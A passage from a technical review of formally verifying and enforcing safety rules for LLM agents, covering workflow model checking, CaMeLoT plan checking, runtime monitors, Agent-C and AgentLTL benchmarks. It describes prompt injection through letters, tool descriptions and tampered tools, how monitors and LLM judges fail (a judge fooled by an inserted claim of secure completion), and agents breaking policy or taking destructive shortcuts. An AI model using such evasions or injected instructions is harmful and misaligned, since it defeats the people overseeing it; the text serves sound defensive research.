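A rule language can also be too weak. Agentproof's language has seven forms of rule, and Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 of their policies fit these forms without past operators. They wrote the policies themselves to use every form, so this is weak evidence that the seven forms are enough. One policy is supposed to require approval for deploying software, but they write it as "deploy, then eventually approve". An agent that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies this formula. The past-time version, "deploy only if approval has already happened", forbids that,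 and a monitor for it needs only one bit of memory.

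## Checking workflows and plans before they run

A monitor detects a missing drug interaction check only when the agent tries to prescribe. If the agent's steps are planned in advance, a program can find the omission before the agent treats anyone. Model checking does this by searching every run the plan allows.

### The clinic's workflow and R2's monitor

Many developers build an agent as a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a decision by the model, and arrows lead to the steps that may come next. Suppose the clinic's workflow has a shortcut for renewals:

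| Node | Next node |
|---|---|
| `get_patient` | decide |
| decide | `check_interactions` for a new drug, `prescribe` for a renewal |
| `check_interactions` | `prescribe` |
| `prescribe` | `notify_pharmacy` |
| `notify_pharmacy` | decide if there is another drug to order, otherwise end |
| end | none |

The developer assumed that a drug the patient already takes needs no new check. But R2 has no exception for renewals, and another doctor may have added warfarin since the last prescription.

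The graph alone doesn't reveal the mistake, because it contains a check and an arrow from the check to `prescribe`. What matters is how the agent got to `prescribe`. The search therefore works with pairs, each made of a node and the state of R2's monitor after that node. Six nodes and three monitor states (unchecked, checked and violated) give 18 possible pairs. Building them is called multiplying the graph by the monitor. The search starts at the beginning and follows every arrow:

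| | Pair | Reached from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_patient`, unchecked | start |
| 2 | decide, unchecked | 1 |
| 3 | `check_interactions`, checked | 2, for a new drug |
| 4 | `prescribe`, violated | 2, for a renewal |

Row 4 breaks the rule, so the search stops and traces its steps back to the start. The result is a counterexample, a path that leads to the violation: `get_patient`, decide, `prescribe`. The developer can use this path to see which arrow to change.

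If renewals go to `check_interactions` instead, the search reaches seven pairs, and none of them is a violation. The agent can repeat the loop any number of times, so the workflow allows infinitely many runs. But the search finds no new pairs after the first round, so the seven pairs cover all the runs.

This result applies to the short version of R2, which covers only tool names. The graph has to record that both calls take the drug from the same variable if the check is to cover the drug as well.

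### When the model may choose anything

The search followed both arrows out of "decide" because nobody can reliably predict which one the model will take. Model checkers handle this by assuming that any choice is possible. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses the term "havoc" for this, and represents the model as a procedure with no code inside that may return any action the system's format allows. If the search finds no violation under this assumption, the result holds however badly the model reasons and whatever instructions it follows from a malicious letter.

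The drawback is false alarms. Suppose ordinary code sets a field called `new_drug`. At one branch, the workflow runs the interaction check only if the field is true. At a later branch, it prescribes if the field is true and otherwise leaves the renewal to staff. No run can skip the check and then prescribe, because the field has the same value at both branches. But the graph contains a path that takes "false" at the first branch and "true" at the second, and a search that ignores the conditions will report it.

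The developer can remove this false alarm by adding the field's value to each pair, which at most doubles the number of pairs. That would be a mistake if the model answered "Is this drug new?" separately at each branch, because it could then give two different answers and the alarm would be real.

### Graphs extracted from code

A hand-drawn graph takes time to make and may not match the code. Agentproof, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, extracts the graph automatically from agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, all widely used frameworks. Each framework needs its own extractor because they store workflows differently. LangGraph lists nodes and arrows, CrewAI takes a list of tasks, and Google ADK nests agents inside one another.

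Agentproof then runs six checks on the graph's structure and uses the search described above to check ordering rules. In one example, an email agent sorts messages by urgency. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the path from the start to the drafting step, where the run gets stuck.

Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows that they had written themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. Five (28%) had structural defects, including a brainstorming workflow whose agents take turns forever. Ten (56%) failed a rule requiring human approval. The results show that the tool finds such mistakes but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how common they are in real software.

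The 56% is also less alarming than it sounds. Xavier and colleagues counted one of the ten as a false alarm and reported a precision of 0.75, which implies three clear mistakes and six debatable cases. The test can miss problems because it checks only whether the workflow has a human step anywhere. A clinic workflow would pass even if a physician reviewed each prescription only after the pharmacy had received it. Agentproof has a stricter option that deletes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the start still leads to a sensitive tool. If it does, some path avoids human approval. Both versions depend on recognizing human steps, which Agentproof does in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name. It would therefore miss a step called `physician_review` and might count one called `humanize_reply`.

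For ordering rules, the researchers compared the search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found every violation that the random runs found for the two most common kinds of rule. It also found one they missed, a path on which an email draft never got its human review.

Agentproof's version of R4 is weaker than the clinic's. Xavier and colleagues define `prescribe -> F notify_pharmacy` to fail only when the agent prescribes again before notifying the pharmacy, so a workflow that prescribes once and ends without a notification passes.

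The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The researchers didn't time the search for ordering rules on graphs of that size, but it is probably fast too, since a three-state monitor gives at most 15,000 node-state pairs to search. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the speed and detection results as "Very Low", their lowest grade, because they come from a single study of 18 workflows.

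Another system, AgentVerify, divides its rules into four families, covering memory, tool calls, calls to external skills, and human approval. Dantas and colleagues say this lets a developer change one family without rechecking the others, and lets different experts review different families. When all the rules must hold on every run, as with the ten lookups, checking the families separately gives the same result as checking them together, though any change to the workflow means checking every family again. The evidence that AgentVerify works is weak. Dantas and colleagues place it among the studies at high risk of bias, which they describe as preprints and early-stage papers with flaws such as limited testing in a single domain or claims of effectiveness without numbers.

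### Plans written before the agent reads anything

A developer can't draw a workflow for every request a physician might make. The alternative is to have the model write a complete program for each request and check that program before it runs. CaMeL, the defense that tracks where each value came from, already has the model write such programs. Its planner sees the user's request but none of the data that the tools will return. Asked to summarize the new letter in patient 17's file and renew the patient's lisinopril, it might write:

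```
file = get_patient(17)
summary = ask_reader("Summarize the new letter", file)
result = check_interactions(17, "lisinopril")
if result == "none":
    rx = prescribe(17, "lisinopril", 10)
    notify_pharmacy(rx)
```

`ask_reader` passes the file to a second model that has no tools. An order for oxycodone in the letter can distort the summary, but it can't add a call to `prescribe`, because the program already exists. The protection is weaker if the physician asks for "whatever the cardiologist recommends", because the drug's name then comes from the letter and the clinic again needs rules about where data came from.

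The program can still be wrong. Meijer points out in *Guardians of the Agents* that the planner reads the descriptions of its tools, and an attacker may have written one of them. The planner can also take a harmful shortcut, as in Meijer's example of a user who asks an agent to delete two text files and gets a plan to delete every file ending in ".txt". This plan satisfies a rule that the two files must be gone afterwards, so the rule must also require that all other files stay as they were. Similarly, if a clinic asks its agent to stop one drug, the rule must require that the patient's other prescriptions stay in place, or a plan that cancels every prescription would pass.

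CaMeL's own policies examine one call at a time while the program is running. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before it starts:

1. CaMeLoT splits the program into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It builds a finite graph of the points in the program. Any branch may go either way, and any loop may repeat or stop.
3. It labels each point with the tool called there, the tools called earlier, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source.
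4. An existing model checker, nuXmv, searches the graph for violations.
5. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path in English and asks the planner for a new program.

### Rules about branching futures

CaMeLoT's rules are in computation tree logic (CTL). A formula in linear temporal logic describes one run, whereas CTL describes all the ways a program could continue from a given point. It puts A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here") before each temporal operator:

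- AG φ: φ is true at every point on every path.
- AF φ: every path reaches a point where φ is true.
- EF φ: at least one path reaches such a point.
- AX φ: φ is true at every possible next point.
- A[φ U ψ]: on every path, ψ eventually becomes true, and φ is true until then.

R4 becomes AG(prescribe → AF notify), and the program above satisfies it. CaMeLoT doesn't model what happens inside a tool, so this result guarantees that the program calls `notify_pharmacy`, not that the message arrives.

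Some CTL rules, such as AG(check → EF prescribe), have no equivalent in linear temporal logic. This one requires that prescribing is still possible after every check. A linear temporal logic rule applies to each run separately, so it has to allow a run in which a good program checks, finds a dangerous interaction and stops. It then also allows a useless program that always stops after the check. The CTL rule rejects the useless program because no path leads from its check to a prescription.

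Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear temporal logic would have been enough for their examples. That is true of the seven rules in their main experiment, but some of the rules they derive from users' requests need CTL. For example, when a user asks the agent to look through recent bank transactions and change the password if any seem suspicious, the rule is that changing the password must still be possible after the agent has read the transactions.

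### Seven rules for a security analyst

The main experiment concerns an agent that handles alerts about possible break-ins to a company's computers. It can investigate an alert, open a ticket, ask the incident response team for approval, and isolate a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. They compared CaMeLoT with a simplified version of CaMeL whose policies looked only at where the data in each call came from:

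| Rule | Formula | Unsafe plan | CaMeL's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A[¬isolate U confirmed] | Isolates the computer before confirming that it is the right one | missed |
| S2 | AG(isolate ∨ block ∨ disable → approval requested) | Isolates it without requesting approval | missed |
| S3 | AF isolate | Never isolates it | missed |
| S4 | AG(open ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) | Opens a ticket and leaves it open | missed |
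| S5 | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) | Isolates it immediately after scanning attachments | missed |
| S6 | AG(isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request approval → ticket opened) | Acts before opening a ticket | missed |
| S7 | AG(block → address trusted) | Blocks a network address taken from untrusted text | caught |

CaMeLoT caught all seven. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that go beyond CaMeL's policies. A fairer comparison would be with a monitor that records earlier calls. It could have stopped the violations of S1, S2, S5 and S6, which are visible by the time the agent makes the forbidden call. Checking the plan has a clearer advantage for S3 and S4, which require something to happen later. Before the agent opens a ticket, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that would leave it open.

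Two of the formulas don't quite express the intended rules. S2 is supposed to require human approval, but it only requires the agent to have requested it. Even the safe plan requests approval and isolates the computer on the next line, without checking the answer. S3 requires isolation in every run, so an agent that correctly identifies a false alarm and doesn't isolate the computer breaks the rule.

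In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans. Nikolaou and colleagues worded some requests to produce bad plans, for example by telling the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the bad plans in all four tests, and the simplified CaMeL caught none. The researchers give no checking times but argue that checking a plan is much less work than running it, which is plausible for a safe plan of only eight calls.

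### What a plan leaves unknown

Some facts are available only once the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies for the AgentDojo benchmark.

The researchers also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks and almost no repair of rejected plans. In 22 tasks, the plans failed to do the job under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the remaining 75: 42 plans succeeded under both and 17 were blocked by both. Since there were no attacks, those 17 blocks stopped legitimate work. In normal use, a plan has to pass both systems, so the policies would have blocked a lot of useful work here, though repair and a stronger planner would probably help.

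CaMeLoT can also raise false alarms, because it treats a value as untrusted whenever it can't determine the value's source in advance. Loops can cause false alarms too. Suppose a plan prescribes three drugs in a loop and notifies the pharmacy of all three afterwards. In CaMeLoT's graph, the loop may repeat forever, so one path never reaches the notification and R4 appears to fail. Either the model checker needs an extra assumption that loops end, or the planner has to move the notification inside the loop.

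*CaMeLoT* relies on the planner writing in a restricted form of Python, without features such as arbitrary "while" loops. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this form is hard to analyze, because errors can divert a program from its visible path and a value's type can change during a run. It recommends a small language designed for security, with bounded loops and simple conditions.

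### Agents that decide as they go

All these methods need a finite workflow or a complete plan. Many agents have neither, because they choose each step after reading the previous result. The graph of such an agent has one decision node with an arrow to every tool and an arrow back from each. The product of this graph and R2's monitor reaches a violation on the first call, and the violation is real because the model can choose `prescribe` first.

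A planner can write branches for situations it expects, such as a warning from the interaction check, but not for everything a patient's file might contain. It could instead write the plan in stages, have each stage checked, and look at the results in between. But once the planner has read the cardiologist's letter, the letter can influence the next stage, so the protection against hidden instructions is lost.

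Defenders of these methods reply that developers can fix the workflow around the model in advance, even if they can't fix the model. Companies often do this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied 20 deployed agents in depth and found that 16 followed predefined workflows. One insurance agent always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. This evidence conflicts with Dantas and colleagues' statement, given without a count, that agents in realistic use mostly plan as they go.

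The reply has two weaknesses. First, the insurance agent decides how to complete each step, so a single node may contain many tool calls that the graph doesn't show. If the clinic's "decide" node could call `prescribe` internally, a search of the graph would miss that call. Second, 17 of the 20 teams had built their own software instead of using a framework, so Agentproof's extractors couldn't read their workflows without extra work.

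Moon and Varshney take the reply further by constraining only the runtime, not the model. In the clinic, the runtime would refuse `prescribe` unless R2's monitor was in the "checked" state. The graph can then keep its arrows from the decision node to every tool, because a refused call has no effect. The proof must show that the runtime's code, which is an ordinary program, refuses every forbidden call.

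Moon and Varshney's safety proof for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, has two parts. The first shows that a simplified runtime never produces a forbidden effect, whatever actions the model sends. The second shows that every step of the real runtime matches a step of the simplified one in a way that preserves the rule against forbidden effects. By induction, the real runtime obeys the rule in runs of any length. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them.

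The guarantee holds only if every effect on the outside world passes through the runtime. If the clinic's agent also had a tool for running database commands, it could write a prescription without calling `prescribe`.

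## Blocking calls and scoring runs

A runtime that refuses forbidden calls can't enforce every rule. In 2000 Fred Schneider worked out which rules the simplest kind of monitor can enforce. Such a monitor can only watch a run and stop it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Such a monitor has access only to the trace so far. If it stops a run at some step, it also stops every other run that begins with the same steps, so the rule must forbid all of them. If the rule forbids a run, the monitor has to stop it at some definite step. These two conditions are Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop runs can enforce only safety properties. The clinic can enforce R1, R2 and R3 this way, but not R4.

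The agent's monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. One example is "Nobody edits the chart between the check and the prescription", because the monitor cannot stop the cardiologist from editing it.

In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave the monitor more powers. It may skip a call and let the run continue, or insert a call of its own. With both powers it can also delay a call, by skipping it and inserting it later. This lets it enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For R4, the monitor could hold back each prescription until the agent asks to notify the pharmacy, and release both calls together. If the agent never asks, no prescription goes out and the rule holds. If every run ends, a monitor with these powers can in principle enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished trace, provided the rule allows an empty run.

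Agents don't fit this theory well because they read each result before making the next call, and a call the monitor is holding back has no result yet. The clinic agent can't notify the pharmacy without the prescription number, which only `prescribe` returns. The clinic could change the tools so that `prescribe` saves a numbered draft and `notify_pharmacy` makes it valid. Or the runtime could insert the missing notifications when the agent tries to finish, but that works only if the pharmacy's system is up.

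### Agent-C's loop

Agent-C skips forbidden calls and has the model write new ones:

1. **Propose.** The model writes a tool name and arguments.
2. **Check.** Agent-C checks the type of each argument, reads the facts about the state that the rules need, and has the solver test the call.
3. **Reject.** Unless the solver approves the call, Agent-C discards it before the tool runs.
4. **Regenerate.** The model writes another call, and the loop repeats up to a fixed number of times.

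The last step depends on how much access the developer has to the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the point where the tool name began and make the rejected choice less likely. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, rewinding raised the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 36.5% to 42.1% and reduced the text the model wrote per step by 40%.

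Repeating the prompt may not help much with closed models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. The error message that Agent-C adds after the last failed attempt probably led to more of the corrections.

### Agent-C on τ-bench

The experiment used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C against no protection, against AgentSpec, and against DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether text complies with a policy written in English. They counted a task towards utility only if the agent completed it and broke no rule. The table gives utility in percent, with conformance in brackets. Agent-C's conformance was 100% in every row.

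| Domain and model | No protection | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-8B | 11.3 (23.5) | 7.2 (69.2) | 29.4 (85.8) | 42.1 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 17.5 (31.4) | 8.4 (79.8) | 32.0 (85.2) | 52.8 |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 25.5 (37.7) | 9.6 (77.1) | 37.4 (84.1) | 53.3 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 71.0 (91.9) | not tested | not tested | 73.6 |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 (93.0) | not tested | not tested | 80.5 |
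| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 12.0 (34.7) | 16.8 (65.8) | 26.7 (65.3) | 39.3 |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 14.7 (30.7) | 24.0 (74.7) | 34.0 (73.3) | 35.2 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 17.3 (35.3) | 17.0 (69.4) | 38.7 (79.3) | 35.8 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 38.0 (71.3) | not tested | not tested | 42.8 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0 (70.0) | not tested | not tested | 43.5 |

The paper's abstract lists conformance without Agent-C as 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. These figures don't match the paper's tables, but Dantas and colleagues repeat them.

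DynaGuard raised conformance in every test, but in the shop the agents completed fewer tasks within the rules with it than with no protection. AgentSpec did much better. Its lower conformance is partly due to how Kamath and colleagues encoded the policy. AgentSpec's predicates are Python functions that can search the whole run, so a more thorough set might have closed some of the gap.

AgentSpec had the higher utility in one case, Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, by 2.9 points. That is between one and two tasks out of 50, and AgentSpec let the agent break a rule in a fifth of its runs. The airline tasks are also a poor basis for such fine comparisons. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

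Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the policy in four of the 17 retail tasks and carried out the full harmful request in five. With Agent-C, no model carried out any harmful request. AgentSpec also prevented all harm in four of its six tests, but it failed to do so in 14% of the airline runs with Qwen3-8B.

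With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary run averaged 333 seconds without protection, 409 under AgentSpec, 480 under Agent-C and 494 under DynaGuard. The researchers didn't separate the time Agent-C's solver took from the time the model spent writing new calls, so a faster solver might not help much.

All five models date from 2025. In a later test by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 82% conformance on the airline tasks with the policy only in its prompt, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 here, but the two tests used different formal rules.

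### Why conformance reaches 100%

Kamath and colleagues measured conformance by checking each finished trace against the same policies that Agent-C had enforced during the run. If Agent-C works as designed, every run that ends without an error will pass this test, whichever model writes the calls. Conformance would also be 100% with an empty specification.

The result is still useful as a test of the software, since a bug could have let a bad call through, but it doesn't test whether the rules match the shop's policy. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the 100% conformance figure as "Very Low" because it comes from two studies in narrow domains. That doubt applies better to the utility figures, since the conformance figure follows from a proof. The weak point of the conformance figure is the translation of the policy into rules.

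The proof doesn't guarantee the gains in utility, because an agent that gave up after every refusal would conform perfectly and complete nothing. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which doesn't count runs that break a rule towards utility. Without protection, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62% of its retail runs, so its utility couldn't have exceeded 38%, a limit that Agent-C removes. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agents completed when rule-breaking is ignored, so we can't tell whether Agent-C also made them better at the tasks.

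AgentSpec's own tests have a similar limit, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. They gave a household robot dangerous instructions in ten categories. Without rules it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the category, and with rules it carried out none. Success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also kept a self-driving system within traffic law in all eight scenarios tested.

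A third test used 750 risky instructions for an agent that writes and runs code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which is consistent with leaving out two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the flaw in question. They inspected the flagged programs by hand, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

### The verifier tax

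Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used the same retail and airline tasks and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 runs. They compared a plain agent with two versions in which the same model plans the next step, writes the call and then, as verifier, approves or rejects it. In one version, the verifier also gets the safety rules. If a call is rejected, the model can try again, up to three attempts per turn, after which the last proposal goes through even if the verifier rejected it.

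The study's best-known result combines two numbers. The verifier blocked up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet the safe success rate was under 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, and 5.3% in the other. These are the percentages without a verifier and with the one that had the safety rules:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
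|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Adding a verifier never lowered the safe success rate (SSR), which was already near zero without one. The data therefore don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the finding, "Enforcement reduces SSR". Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax", the phrase in their paper's title, to mean the extra computation. The versions with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

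In most of the violations, the agent supplied data it hadn't obtained from the customer or the records. The study counts this as a violation even if the task ends correctly, and reports it in 93.7% of all retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B.

That safe success rate is hard to reconcile with a verifier that blocks 94% of violations. It means that at least 280 of the 345 runs under either verifier contained a violation that got through. If those were only 6% of the attempts, the verifier would have blocked more than 4,000 others. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 series of rejections, over 95% of them a single rejection, so the two percentages must measure different things. The audit that produced the safe success rate examined where values came from, but the verifier has no record of this, and its instructions concentrate on changes made before an identity check.

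The audit may also be too strict. Sah and colleagues give one airline run by GPT-OSS-20B as an example of a safe success after a rejection, but their results include no safe successes for that model and setting.

### Why the two studies differ

Weak models may not be the explanation, although Sah and colleagues caution that larger ones might recover better from a rejection. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, yet under Agent-C it completed around 40% of the tasks within the rules. Agent-C also helped weak models most, raising utility in the shop by 31 points for Qwen3-8B and by less than three for GPT-5. Model strength may still matter through the simulated customers, which also differed. Sah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B for that role, and a weak model playing the customer can spoil a run by giving the agent poor information.

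Dantas and colleagues point to what happens after a violation, where Agent-C produces a compliant alternative "instead of only blocking". But the models in the verifier study could also try again, and they received a written reason for each rejection. Blocking didn't lower their success rate much either. Runs with rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 21.3% for runs with neither. The rule that lets the last proposal through had little effect, because agents reached their last proposal in only 28 runs, and ending those runs instead would have changed the outcome of one.

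Differing definitions of a violation probably explain more of the difference. Agent-C's rule for looking up an order requires an earlier successful lookup of the customer who owns it, but doesn't restrict where the details in that lookup came from. The verifier study can therefore count a run as unsafe even if it conforms under Agent-C. Applying that study's audit to Agent-C's traces would show how much of the difference the definitions account for. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures.

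Sah and colleagues propose closing the gap with a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't retrieved earlier. In the clinic, let appeared(p) be true of any event that contains patient p's number, and record the user's request as an event. The rule is then:

> G ∀p, d, x (prescribe(p, d, x) → Y O appeared(p))

An ordinary monitor can check this, but the rule doesn't ensure that the agent has the right patient. If the numbers of patients 17 and 23 have both appeared, either number passes.

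### Scoring one clinic run

A specification can also serve purely as a measuring instrument, and then the choice of score matters as much as the rules. AgentLTL gives each rule i a weight wᵢ and computes:

> C = 1 − (sum of the weights of the broken rules ÷ sum of all the weights).

Suppose the clinic scores runs on R1 to R4 and 16 rules about paperwork, such as the format of a note, and gives every rule a weight of 1. In the original run, the agent prescribes amoxicillin without checking for interactions but obeys all the paperwork rules. In another run, the agent checks for interactions but makes three paperwork mistakes. Both runs complete the task.

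| Score | No interaction check | Three paperwork mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | 0 | 0 |
| Safe success | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted score | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The weighted score ranks the dangerous run higher. Conformance and safe success rank the two runs equally, which isn't much better. Averaging makes the problem worse. An agent that skips the interaction check in every run still has an average weighted score of 0.95, while its conformance is 0%.

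The clinic could give R2 a larger weight. R2 would need a weight above 16 for a run that breaks only R2 to score below a run that breaks every paperwork rule. With a weight of 17, the two runs score 0.53 and 0.56. A clearer solution is to treat the grave rules as a gate, so that a run that breaks any of them scores zero. RAS-Eval uses a gate in its secure completion rate, which is zero if an attack succeeds and otherwise the share of the task's requirements that the agent met. If the clinic used R1 to R4 as the gate and gave partial credit for paperwork, the run without the check would score 0, and the run that met 13 of the 16 paperwork rules would score 0.81.

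Elkoussy and Perez generate their benchmark's rules automatically from a correct reference run, and one early arithmetic error can break every rule about later values. They therefore give rules about exact arguments a low weight and put about 73% of the total weight on the order and number of calls. This makes sense for arithmetic exercises, but in the clinic the dose is an exact argument, and a tenfold error would lower the agent's score very little.

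### Blocking and training with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez used the weighted score to compare two ways of responding to violations. They tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. "Block-and-warn" blocks a forbidden call and explains why, but lets it through if the model repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

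| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved the scores of five models, most of all DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the lowest initial score. The two models that did slightly worse had started with the highest scores. For six of the seven, a warning worked better than ending the run. This supports the idea that a chance to continue helps, but the scoring method favors warnings because a run that ends early also breaks rules requiring calls it had no chance to make. In a clinic, ending the run may still be safer. Block-and-warn can't guarantee R1 because an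 agent that insists on an overdose succeeds on the second attempt, although the models rarely insisted.

Without enforcement, most of the lost score came from calls in the wrong order. Scores and correct answers correlated overall, but a correct answer did not reliably indicate correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs but had a weighted score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered correctly in only 43% and scored 0.874.

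Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short exercises, with this score making up half the reward and correct answers a quarter. Accuracy on the full benchmark then rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and the weighted score from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9. The untrained model had often cycled through the tools without making progress.

The reward also depended on correct answers, and the researchers didn't train a model without the compliance part of the reward, so the experiment can't show how much the rules contributed. The trained model still got no answers right on procedures that combined nested loops with branches. With a weighted score of 0.775, it also still broke many rules, so this kind of training doesn't replace a monitor.

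### What the trace leaves out

All these scores depend on what the log contains. Fu and colleagues' RAS-Eval also records parts of the computer's state after each step. It works out which predicates are true at each point, turns the recorded run into a model with a single path, and uses the model checker nuXmv to evaluate the rules on it. To limit the work, it looks only at the files and other facts that the rules mention.

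Checking intermediate states makes a large difference when an attack leaves no trace in the final state. In one example from RAS-Eval, a script creates a forbidden folder and a later step deletes it, so the final state looks clean. The researchers counted 93.8% of attacks as successful when they included the intermediate states, but only 73.9% when they scored the same runs on the final state alone. For attacks hidden in the code of add-on packages, the figure fell from 94.5% to 20%. In the clinic, a score based on the final records would miss a prescription that the agent issued, sent to the pharmacy and then deleted.

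Fu and colleagues also compared RAS-Eval with language models acting as judges. They changed the transcripts without changing what the agent had done, for example by adding a sentence claiming that the task was completed securely. A judge that read the transcript reversed its security verdict under at least one of four such changes in 25% of cases, and a judge that could also inspect the files reversed its verdict in 41%. RAS-Eval never changed its verdict, because its rules don't use the altered parts of the transcript. That result is guaranteed by design, like Agent-C's 100%, and the verdicts can still be wrong if the rules are wrong.

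The attacks also show that blocking calls can fail when the malicious code is inside a tool, because the call itself looks normal. ClawGuard, one of the defenses that Fu and colleagues tested, compares each proposed call with a set of rules. With GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, it cut the success rate of attacks through text returned by tools from 5% to 0.5%, and of attacks through add-on packages from 34% to 9.5%. When the malicious code was inside a tool, every attack succeeded with or without ClawGuard. Inspecting and repairing the tools' code before the run cut the success rate of those attacks to 1.5%. The researchers had refined all these attacks until they worked, so the rates don't show how often real attacks would succeed. But the clinic's monitor has the same weakness. If somebody tampers with `check_interactions` so that it always reports no interactions, the agent can obey R2 in every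 run and still prescribe a dangerous combination.

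## From a written policy to formal rules

The clinic example began with four ready-made rules, but they were incomplete because an agent could follow all of them without ever reading a patient's allergies. A real clinic has to work out which rules it needs and then translate them from English into formal rules without changing their meaning.

### Finding the requirements

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries look for missing rules with a hazard analysis. One common method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), concentrates on harm that arises from the way parts interact, even when every part works. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt it to agents in five steps:

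1. List everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly.
2. List what each of them values.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss.
4. Work out what the agent could do to cause that loss.
5. Decide which losses are worth preventing, and write a requirement for each.

Here is part of the analysis for the clinic:

| Who | Loss | What the agent could do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Allergic reaction | Prescribe without reading the allergies | Read the allergies before prescribing |
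| Patient | Loss of privacy | Send the pharmacy the whole file | Send only the prescription |
| Patient | Late treatment | Prescribe and tell nobody | R4 |
| Physician | Loss of control over treatment | Prescribe a drug that a letter recommends | Prescribe only what the physician ordered |

The first row supplies the missing allergy rule. Standard STPA also has a checklist for step 4. For each action, the analyst considers what happens if the system omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. For `notify_pharmacy`, omission leads to R4. Bad timing suggests a rule the clinic doesn't have yet, because the pharmacy might hand out a drug that the physician has since cancelled.

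These requirements are still in English, and translating them into formal rules can introduce mistakes. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting and tells a colleague that the meeting clashed with the user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. One of their requirements is that the agent promptly notifies all attendees of a change. In the formal version, an email to every attendee must directly follow each update. If "directly" means "in the next call", no run that updates a meeting with two attendees can satisfy the rule, because only one email can come next. A deadline of a few calls would express "promptly" better.

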